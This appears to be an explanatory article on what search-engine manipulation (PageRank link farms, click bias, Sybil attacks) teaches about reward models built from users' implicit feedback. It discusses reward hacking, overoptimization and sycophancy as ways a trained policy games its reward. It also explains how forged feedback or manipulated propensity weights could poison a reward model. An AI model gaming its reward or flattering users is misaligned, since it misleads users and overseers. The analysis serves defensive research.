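# What search engine manipulation teaches about reward models built from aggregated implicit feedback

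## Links, clicks and ratings as signs of approval

An endorsement signal is any recorded human act that a computer system treats as approval of an item, such as a link to a web page, a click on a search result, a vote, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Search engines have ranked pages partly by such signals since the late 1990s, and people have forged them for most of that time because a high place in the results brings visitors and money. Developers of AI language models now use similar signals as training data. They build a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. How much AI developers can learn from the history of search depends on how alike the two systems are.

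### Why search engines turned to links

The first web search engines indexed the text on each page and returned the pages that contained the words in the query. This produced far more matches than anyone could read, often in a poor order. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described Google, a prototype they had built as doctoral students at Stanford. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. On one popular engine, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day.

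The trouble arose partly because authors control the text of their own pages. Some advertisers had learned to write pages that misled the engines, and Brin and Page noted that companies already sold this as a service. Metadata (descriptive text in a page's code that visitors do not see) had largely failed as an aid to ranking because people abused it heavily.

Text is a weak guide even when page owners are honest. *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, gives the example of the query "Harvard". Over a million pages used the word, and the university's home page did not use it most often or most prominently. Several of the main search engines did not have the phrase "search engines" anywhere on their pages. Kleinberg therefore turned to links. Someone who links to a page has in some measure vouched for it, so links hold a great deal of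 "latent human judgment". Brin and Page relied on the same idea when they indexed a page under the clickable words of links to it, since outsiders often described a page more accurately than its owner did.

Kleinberg acknowledged that links are a weak sign of approval, since people make many of them only to help visitors move around a site and advertisers pay for others. Simply counting links also gave odd results. For the query "java", the most linked pages in his sample included two good sources on the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop.

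PageRank, the method in Google's prototype, counts links unequally. A link is worth more when it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and less when that page links to many others. Brin and Page explained it with an imaginary "random surfer" who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links, but now and then gets bored and jumps to another page at random. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. In the form that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use, the score r of a page p is

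r(p) = c × Σ r(q)/outlinks(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, outlinks(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The constant c is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. (They printed the formula without dividing by N, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

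Suppose, for example, that a web has three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With c at 0.85, the scores are about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page. To find the scores for a real web, a computer gives every page the same starting value and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours on an ordinary workstation of the time.

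Much of the formula's appeal was that no employee of the search engine had to judge any page. But its last term gives every page a small score merely for existing, which would matter once people could create pages by the thousand. Brin and Page thought restricting the random jump to a chosen page or group of pages could make the system nearly impossible to mislead.

Besides linking to pages, people click on some search results and pass over others. Brin and Page expected some of the most interesting research to come from usage records, which companies guarded because they were commercially valuable. Such a click is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a system records in ordinary use and treats as a judgement. Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice between two answers.

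### From ratings to a reward model

AI developers first built reward models for language from explicit feedback. After its initial training, a language model can predict the next word of a text, but this is a different skill from answering a question helpfully, and nobody can write down a formula for "helpful". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of people's choices instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a set of models based on its earlier GPT-3. Paid workers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Workers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the researchers trained a reward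 model on these pairs.

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, R. To connect that number with people's choices, developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *RENEW* (2026) writes it, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = logistic(R(A) − R(B))

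where logistic(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. The quantity it minimises is −log P(preferred over rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

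The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. A high score means that people would probably choose the answer over the alternatives, but it does not show that the answer is good. People's choices are also noisy, and workers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

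Feedback from ordinary use seldom comes in pairs. A user sees one answer and copies it or does not. Here a developer can train a yes/no classifier, a model that estimates the probability p that an answer will draw the signal in question. If s is 1 when the signal appeared and 0 when it did not, training minimises

−[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

averaged over all the recorded answers, and p then serves as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a classifier at Meta to predict whether users would put a heart on a chatbot's reply. They list other signals that would fit the same method, among them thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user comes back the next day. Such a classifier estimates how likely people are to react, and a reaction is only loosely tied to satisfaction. Plenty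 of satisfied users do nothing at all.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did not maximise the score alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, the core of their objective was the average of

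R(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The method worked well enough to spread: raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

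The penalty is meant to keep a policy from pushing the score up too far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classes it as a form of reward hacking, where a policy scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

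RLHF is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how developers also train models by imitation and, in areas such as mathematics where a program can check the result, with rewards that need no human opinion. Developers still use learned rewards for style and preference, which a program can't check this way, and Lambert calls the reward in those cases "at best a proxy objective".

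### Paid raters and ordinary users

About 40 contractors produced the ratings for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A developer with this arrangement knows who the raters are, decides what they see and can drop a careless one. But it is expensive, and Han and colleagues object that trained annotators following a rulebook may not want what everyday users want.

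Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a company can gather users' clicks and copies from its logs without interrupting anyone, so the data cost little and grow with the product. But nobody screened the users or told them what to look for. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as sparse and "occasionally adversarial".

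A user's thumbs-up falls between a link on someone's home page and a comparison by a paid rater. It is explicit, like the comparison, because the user presses the button to pass judgement. But it is more like the link in that no one asked for that particular rating, no one checks it, and the few people who give one are self-selected.

### One score that something tries to raise

PageRank and a reward model built from user feedback have the same basic design. Many people perform small acts for their own reasons, a system combines those acts into one score, and something then tries to raise the score. A student links to a physics site because classmates need it, and an office worker copies a draft email in order to send it. These acts are informative because neither person is trying to rank the web or train a model, so neither has a motive to mislead. People gain that motive when the score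 starts to decide something of value. Marinos and Krause compared PageRank with the goals of AI systems on roughly these grounds in 2010.

Site owners, not search companies, try to raise PageRank scores, whereas AI developers themselves try to raise the reward, and they automate the work. A false link raises the score of its target and, to a lesser extent, the scores of the pages that the target links to, while a false rating can change the score of any answer that the reward model treats as similar, including answers that no person has rated.

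Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, including the following three. In the regressional form, the measure equals the true goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. In the extremal form, selection reaches unfamiliar cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the person using the measure breaks the relationship by intervening.

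The adversarial form needs a second party with different aims who knows which measure will decide the outcome and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one version with a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, so a dead cobra became a much less reliable sign that there was one snake fewer. Links also became less reliable as signs of approval once a high rank was worth money, because the owner of the target page might have bought or made them.

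Three different troubles can spoil an endorsement signal, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is honest bias, where the total misleads even though nobody is trying to influence it. Wang and colleagues give the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to treat copying as approval will undervalue good conversation, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

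Outsiders also forge signs of approval. Someone who wants to raise an item's score, or lower a rival's, creates pages that exist only to hold links, automates clicks, or votes from many fake accounts. This is called feedback poisoning when the false feedback is meant to change a model that learns from it. Forgers have budgets and react to defences, so the cost of each fake matters a great deal.

A trained policy can game a reward model even when every rating is sincere, because training changes the answers that people rate. If people tend to reward flattery, training will make the policy more sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A check for fake accounts would find nothing, because the users are real and they did like the answer. It is also less clear that there is an adversary. A link seller deliberately exploits what the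 search engine measures, whereas a training algorithm can push a policy toward answers the reward model overrates without anyone intending it, which is closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form of Goodhart's law.

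## Bias in feedback when nobody is cheating

Even honest users leave a distorted record of what they like. They can click only on results they have noticed, and they tend to trust whatever the search engine put at the top. A result near the top of the page therefore gets more clicks than the same result would get lower down, which search researchers call position bias. Anyone who ranks results by counting each click as a vote is partly copying the old ranking into the new one.

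### Where people look before they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell students using Google to answer ten set questions. The 29 students with usable recordings from the first round looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked far more often on the first.

To test whether the first result was simply better, the researchers ran a second round in which a server between the browser and Google controlled the order of the results. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges saw the results in shuffled order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

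When the results were in their normal order and a student clicked on just one of the top two, the student chose the first result 19 times out of 20 if the judges thought it was better. When the judges preferred the second result, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. With the top two swapped, students chose the second result 7 times out of 17 when the judges preferred it. The counts are small, but the gap between 19 in 20 and 2 in 7 is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers called this preference for the first result trust bias.

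Students considered more than the order of the results. When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But students also accepted worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average rank that the judges had given the clicked result worsened from 2.67 to 3.27. So a click also depends on the quality of the other results, and a mediocre page can get a click among poor results that it would not get among good ones.

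Joachims and colleagues therefore stopped treating clicks as absolute judgements and compared each clicked result with the skipped results ranked above it. Suppose someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5. Most people read downwards, so this user probably saw results 2 and 4 and passed over them. We can reasonably infer that result 3 is better than result 2, and result 5 is better than results 2 and 4. The click on result 1 gives no such comparison because no result ranked above it. In the first round, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference.

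Another rule prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. Its accuracy was even higher at first, at 84.1%, but fell to 70.0% on the reversed pages. Google's order was already fairly good, so even a user who always clicked the top result would have scored 62.4% by this rule.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that under the rule about skipped results, the preferred result is always the lower one. Every inferred preference therefore contradicts the order on the page, and a system trained on such preferences tends to reverse the list. The rule is also of little use for a chatbot that shows one answer at a time, because the user has nothing to skip.

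### Giving rarely seen results more weight

The 2016 paper corrects individual clicks instead. In its simplest model, a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance of looking depends only on the position k. If r is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one, then

P(click) = p(k) × r

where p(k) is the propensity, here the chance that a user looks at position k. Plain counting understates a relevant result by the factor p(k). The remedy is to count each click as 1/p(k), and the absence of a click as zero. Averaged over many users, the count is then

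p(k) × r × 1/p(k) = r

which no longer depends on position. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. To judge a new ranking, the researchers take every recorded click, note the position that the new ranking would give the clicked result, divide it by the propensity of the position where the user actually saw the result, and average. The ranking with the lowest average is best. The method needs every relevant result to have some chance of being seen, since no weight can restore a click on a page that nobody looked at.

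The propensities come from a small experiment in which the search engine, for some users, swaps the top result with one from a random lower position. Some users then see a page at the top while others see the same page lower down, and the ratio of its click rates estimates how much less often people look at the lower position. Ratios are enough because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking scores best.

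Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles, using seven days of swaps and 21 days of ordinary clicks. They then mixed results from two rankings on one page and counted which ranking drew more clicks. The weighted ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. In simulations, the unweighted method hardly improved as the researchers added data, because more clicks reduce random error but not the bias.

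Results from a much larger search engine are less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested correction methods on data from Baidu's release of 1.2 billion search sessions. It found strong position bias, and the corrections improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words in a query to words in a document, beat every model the study trained on clicks.

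Hager and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Baidu's own ranking may have left little room for improvement, and the experts judged many documents unlike those users had seen. Users and experts may also want different things. If they do, a perfect correction would show what users would have clicked on if they had looked at every result, which may not be what a careful judge would choose.

The model of how people look through results may also be wrong. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) reports that weighting by position worked well only on simulated clicks that followed the position model. In other models, a user's earlier clicks affect whether they read further. Users also differ, and *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) shows that using a single set of propensities for all of them removes the guarantee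 of an unbiased result.

### From clicks to copied answers

A chatbot user generally sees the answer, so the problem is whether they react to it rather than whether they notice it. Here the propensity is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a recorded sign of satisfaction. In a hypothetical example, people like factual answers and chat replies equally well but copy them at very different rates.

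| | Factual answers | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 50% | 5% |
| Answers with a recorded copy | 40% | 4% |
| Weight of each copy | 2 | 20 |
| Satisfaction after weighting | 80% | 80% |

The raw counts make factual answers look ten times as good. Weighting removes the difference, provided that someone knows the 50% and the 5%.

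ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to learn these rates and users' satisfaction together. It starts from the equation

Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the system recorded a copy, Y* is 1 if the user was satisfied, and T is 1 if the user was inclined to act. This puts every answer in one of four groups. A satisfied user who is inclined to act copies the answer. The other three groups leave no trace: satisfied users who don't bother to copy, dissatisfied users who would have copied a better answer, and dissatisfied users who would not have copied anything. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as a failure gets the satisfied but passive users wrong.

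Two small networks, built on top of a language model, read the prompt and the answer. One estimates the probability y that the user is satisfied, and the other the probability t that the user is inclined to act. A copied answer counts as certainly satisfactory. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user was satisfied anyway:

w = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

The numerator is the chance of a satisfied but passive user, and the denominator is the chance of no copy. Wang and colleagues add tiny constants to keep the calculation stable. With the rates in the table, w is 67% for an uncopied factual answer and 79% for an uncopied chat reply, so the missing copy is mild evidence against the factual answer and almost none against the chat reply.

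The satisfaction network then learns like an ordinary yes/no classifier of user signals, except that its target for an uncopied answer is w instead of 0. The other network learns similarly. After each update, the program recalculates w from the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if they knew every user's true satisfaction. The example shows why. Of all chat replies, 4% have a copy and count as 1, and the other 96% count as about 0.79, so the average is 0.80, the true rate.

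But the theorem holds only if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones, and the copies alone cannot establish that because they reveal only the product of y and t. A copy rate of 4% fits both 80% satisfaction with 5% copying and 8% satisfaction with 50% copying. With the second pair, the formula gives a w of about 4.2% and an average of 8%, so it would return 8% even if true satisfaction were 80%. Exchanging y and t would also fit the records equally well, because the equations treat them alike. (This is derived from the published equations; Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.) Search engines can tell y and t apart by showing the same page in two positions. A chatbot developer needs other outside information, such as answers from a random sample of users asked whether they were satisfied.

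To test the method, the researchers took three public datasets in which people or AI models had explicitly rated answers, reduced the ratings to good or bad, and used these to simulate users copying answers. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
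|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Earlier methods thus already provided most of the improvement over the naive approach. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a policy based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 gave safe replies 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% for the naive reward model and 91% for the best competing method they tested.

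The simulation leaves out the situation that motivates the method, in which satisfied users copy one kind of answer more often than another. According to the paper, a simulated user always acted when the rating was good and acted half the time when it was bad. The rate for bad ratings has no effect on the data, because a dissatisfied user leaves no copy either way. The researchers then hid some of the good signals at random, which tests only whether the method can cope with missing copies. The simulation also conflicts with an assumption in the derivation, that for a given answer the inclination to act does not depend on satisfaction. It is therefore still unknown how well ImplicitRM would do on real copies.

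### Mouse movements as feedback

Satisfied users rarely give feedback, so another approach is to record something that nearly everyone does. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note that only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas people at a computer move the mouse all the time. They collected 1,336 questions that 59 paid online workers asked chatbots about Wikipedia topics. About ten times a second, their website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

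For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Models that used only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, reached 64% with mouse and gaze data, 63% without the gaze data, and 61% without the mouse data. Workers tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read more of it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, probably because people have to move the pointer into the text box to scroll.

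Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on mouse-based predictions raised it by 0.35. Adding the gaze data made the predictions more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19, so more accurate predictions did not reliably make better training data. In a small check with 30 prompts and one of the models, human raters also favoured the results of training with mouse and gaze data over those of training with text alone.

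Position matters here too. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and when they saw answers one after another, 70% of their explicit judgements favoured the latest. The predictor also needs a record of someone reading the answer, so it cannot score new answers that nobody has seen, as a reward model does throughout policy training. The researchers warn that their findings may encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

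### What weighting does to a forged copy

All of these corrections assume that each sign of approval comes from a real user. In the example of the copied answers, users copied 40 of 1,000 chat replies, and each copy has a weight of 20, so estimated satisfaction is 80%. If a forger copies ten of the other replies, the raw copy rate rises only from 4% to 5%, but the weighted estimate rises to 100%. Ten forged copies among 1,000 factual answers would raise the estimate from 80% to only 82%.

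This is derived from the weights, not from an experiment. Each recorded copy of a chat reply stands in for 19 satisfied users who did nothing, so a forged copy adds 19 satisfied users who don't exist. The weighting gives the forger no advantage over other chat replies, whose copies carry the same weight, but it does give an advantage over other kinds of answer. That advantage matters when one reward model scores every kind and the policy can learn to produce more of whichever kind scores higher.

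Ordinary mistakes are less dangerous, at least in search. Joachims and colleagues proved that mistaken clicks do not change which ranking scores best in the long run, as long as people who look at a result are more likely to click on it if it is relevant. But their model assumes that people look at a result before clicking on it, even by mistake, so mistaken clicks become rarer further down the page at the same rate as genuine ones. A script can click on the tenth result as easily as on the first, and if only a tenth of users look that far down, each of its clicks there counts ten times.

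ImplicitRM has no explicit weight of 20, but repeated training can produce the same effect. If the estimated copying rate for chat replies stays at 5%, the satisfaction estimate will settle at the observed copy rate divided by 5%, as it would with weighting. If the estimated copying rate rises as well, some of the forged copies will be attributed to that higher rate instead of to satisfaction. Wang and colleagues assume that a copy always means approval and leave accidental copies to future work.

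An attacker could also target the weights. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) identifies similar weights as a possible target in systems that judge a new policy from old records. In the example, anyone who could lower the estimated copying rate for chat replies from 5% to 2.5% would double the value of every copy, real or forged.

The obvious defence is to limit the weights, which statisticians already do by setting a floor on the propensities, because a few very heavily weighted clicks make an estimate unstable. With a floor of 20%, no copy counts more than five times, and the ten forged copies add 5 percentage points instead of 20. But the estimate from honest feedback for chat replies drops from 80% to 20%, so most of the original bias comes back. Lowering the floor would reduce the undervaluing of quiet users but give forgers more influence.

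*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) tested an extreme case in which simulated users did the reverse of what the click model predicted and mostly clicked on irrelevant results. A correction method with a built-in safety margin got drastically worse as the data grew, because the margin shrinks as clicks accumulate and the method relies on them more. The paper's alternative removes any incentive to move a result much higher or lower than an existing, trusted ranking would put it. With fixed limits, the worst losses were about 10%, 12% and 20% on three datasets. Such limits also restrict improvements, so Gupta and colleagues suggest loosening them as data accumulate, but this would eventually remove the protection against anyone who can keep supplying false clicks.

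A developer should therefore look for forgeries before applying the weights, and look hardest where genuine signals are rarest. The filters that advertising companies use against click fraud would be inadequate if they ignored disturbances too small to matter in the raw counts, as ten extra copies in a thousand might be, because the weights can magnify them. Paying raters to judge a random sample of chat replies would help with both bias and forgery, since the resulting estimate of satisfaction wouldn't depend on who copies what, and outsiders couldn't add votes to the sample.

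## Fake links and what they cost to make

Google's founders expected forged links to be too expensive to matter much. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and two Stanford colleagues called personalised PageRank, where the random jumps lead only to a chosen page or group of pages, "virtually immune" to manipulation by commercial interests. To rise in the ranking, a site would have to persuade an important page, or a great many unimportant ones, to link to it. At worst, companies would buy links on important sites as advertisements, and the paper treated this as under control because the links would cost money.

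The same passage describes, with less confidence, a compromise in which the surfer jumps to the home page of any web server, because someone could set up many servers and point them all at one site. Ordinary PageRank, where the surfer may land on any page, is even more exposed because a new page costs much less than a new server.

### How spammers get links

The most direct method is a link farm, a set of pages that exist only to link to a target page and raise its rank. One person can generate thousands of these pages with a script. Spammers also pay the owners of established sites for links, or post links in blog comments and on unmoderated bulletin boards so that a respectable page appears to endorse the target. A slower method is to publish something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, wait for people to link to it, and then link from there to the target. Those people's links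 are sincere, but they also help raise the rank of a page those people may never have seen.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a link "hijacked" if it comes from a page the spammer doesn't control. A spammer can try to collect many such links but has little influence over how much each is worth. With farm pages, the spammer decides both how many there are and where they link.

### The best link farm

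Suppose a spammer has one target page and k farm pages, and no outside pages link to any of them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that the target scores highest if every farm page links only to the target and the target links only to farm pages. In the simplest such arrangement, the target links back to all of them.

The target's score follows from the PageRank formula. Let t be the score of the target and b the score of each farm page. As before, c is the chance that the surfer follows a link, and N is the number of pages on the web. The target receives the whole of what k farm pages pass on, and each farm page receives a k-th of what the target passes on:

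t = c × k × b + (1 − c)/N

b = c × t/k + (1 − c)/N

Putting the second equation into the first gives

t = c² × t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and, since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c),

t = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

If all the scores on the web add up to 1, the average page scores 1/N, so the target scores (ck + 1)/(1 + c) times the average. With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000 farm pages, this is 851/1.85, or about 460 times the average, with no links from outside the farm.

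Together, the farm's 1,001 pages have the same total score as 1,001 average pages. The spammer has only moved nearly half of that total onto one page, which leaves each of the others with about 0.54 times the average score. The fraud is in the number of pages, because PageRank gives every page a small score for existing and cannot detect that one person made a thousand of them.

The target's links back to the farm also raise its score. If the target linked to nothing, it would score only 128 times the average. Linking back multiplies this by 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6, because a surfer who reaches the target keeps returning to it until the next random jump. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that a page can often multiply its PageRank by three to four with one partner, if the two link only to each other.

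*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) shows the effect of fake links on the three-page web from the earlier PageRank example, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. B starts with the lowest score, 0.21. Its owner creates one fake page, removes B's link to C, and links B and the fake page only to each other. B's score rises to just over 0.4, while C's falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

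Hopcroft and Sheldon propose scoring a page by the chance that the surfer reaches it before the next random jump. This score ignores what the surfer does after arriving, so a page gains nothing from its own outgoing links. For the farm of 1,000 pages, this would remove the factor of 3.6. The farm would still benefit from its number of pages, because a random jump would still be a thousand times as likely to land in the farm as on any one honest page.

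### What a farm page is worth

In the formula for t, each additional farm page raises the target's score by the same amount, c/(1 + c) times the average score (about 0.46 times). This holds while the farm is small compared with the web, since a very large farm would noticeably increase N. A spammer who wants twice the score needs about twice as many pages, and only the cost of those pages limits the score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list domain registration, hosting, hardware and the spammer's time as costs.

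If a page costs one cent, a score 460 times the average costs $10. If every page needs its own domain at $10 a year, the same score costs $10,000 a year. The 1998 idea of sending the surfer only to home pages would have made each useful fake page more expensive in this way, though it would not have stopped anyone from building a link farm.

The formula also lets us compare building links with buying them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that hijacked links raise the target's score by the same amount as some number of extra farm pages. Their equations imply that a link passing on one average score is worth 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, farm pages. So a link from a page with 100 times the average score and 50 outgoing links passes on two average scores and is worth about 13 farm pages. A link from a page with 10,000 times the average score and 20 outgoing links is worth more than 3,300.

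A spammer will pay for the second link if it costs less than 3,300 farm pages and the higher rank brings in more than the link costs. The 1998 paper was right that bought links cost money, but the price deters only people who expect to earn less than that from the higher rank.

### Alliances between farms

Farm owners can also improve their scores by cooperating. Suppose two spammers have 1,000 farm pages each, and each target scores 460 times the average. If every farm page links to both targets, the scores stay the same, since each target gains from the other's farm what it loses from its own. But if the two targets drop their links to the farm pages and link only to each other, each scores about 851 times the average.

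The two farms' combined score is still 2,002 times the average page's score. Before the alliance, the targets sent much of their score back to farm pages, where it didn't help the spammers. In the alliance, the targets pass it to each other, and each farm page has only the minimum score of 0.15.

Larger alliances have to share the gains. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages. If every target links to every other, all ten gain, and the smallest farm gains most. If the targets link in a ring instead, the largest farm would do better alone, so its owner might leave or charge the others for staying. Members also have a reason to turn away small farms. For example, two farms with 20 and 10 pages should admit a third only if it has at least 16 pages.

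These ideal structures are easy to recognise, at least when a script has built them. An unusually large group of pages with exactly the same number of links is nearly always spam, according to earlier work that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite. Spammers can make the pattern less regular by giving up a little rank. Another test is to look for groups of pages whose total score is far higher than the score they receive from outside, but bloggers who often link to one another can produce much the same pattern.

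### Why no symmetric score is safe

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a very large class of scores shares PageRank's weakness. The attacker in their theorem uses Sybil identities, which are accounts, pages or users that one party controls and passes off as independent.

The theorem concerns functions that score each member of a network in which members may express trust in one another. Such a function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the members are. As Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics*, this means that if two members swap names and all their links, they also swap scores. PageRank with a uniform random jump is symmetric.

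An attacker may add any number of fake members, choose all the links that they and the attacker's own page make, and divide the trust the attacker already receives among the fakes, but can't change anyone else's opinions. A function is rank-sybilproof if no such attack lets the attacker or any of the fakes catch up with a member who used to score higher. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

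Tang sketches the proof. Suppose C scores higher than B. B's owner makes a fake copy of every other member and links the copies to one another, and to B, exactly as the originals are linked. The enlarged network then has two identical halves that share B. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so it must give C and the copy of C the same score. B's owner controls that copy and so now has an identity that scores as high as C.

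In the three-page web, this takes two fake pages, a copy of A and a copy of C. B now links to both C and C's copy, and both A and A's copy link to B. With c at 0.85, PageRank gives all five pages a score of exactly 0.2, so B has caught up with C. The two-page loop would have helped B more, but it exploits a peculiarity of PageRank, whereas copying the network works against any symmetric function.

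Copying everything would be expensive on the real web, but Loiseau also gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker may add only one fake.

Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that the standard is very strict. A function fails if a single attacker in a single possible network can catch up with a single rival, and the theorem does not measure how much damage an attack does or what it costs. Their own score, for example, limits the damage, because an owner who only rearranges a page's outgoing links can never overtake a page with at least twice the score.

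*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) models what spam costs. Spammers can create pages and change their own links for free but must pay to take over existing pages, and a few trusted pages cannot be taken over at any price. A ranking's spam resistance is how much spammers must spend relative to the share of the total score they capture. Any ranking that ignores the list of trusted pages has zero resistance. Given two identical, unconnected copies of a web, it must give at least half of the total score to one of them, and that copy could be the fake one, which cost nothing to make.

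### Scores that depend on where you stand

Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil identities. One of them treats links as pipes with limited capacity. C's reputation from A's point of view is the maximum flow, the most that can run from A to C through all the pipes at once.

Suppose every link in the three-page web has a capacity of 1. Measured from A, C scores 2, because one unit can flow directly and another through B, while B scores 1. If B's owner adds a thousand fake pages behind B, B still scores 1, because everything that reaches B or the fakes has to come through A's single link to B, and the fakes cannot increase that link's capacity. To raise B's score, the attacker would have to win more trust from A or from a page A trusts.

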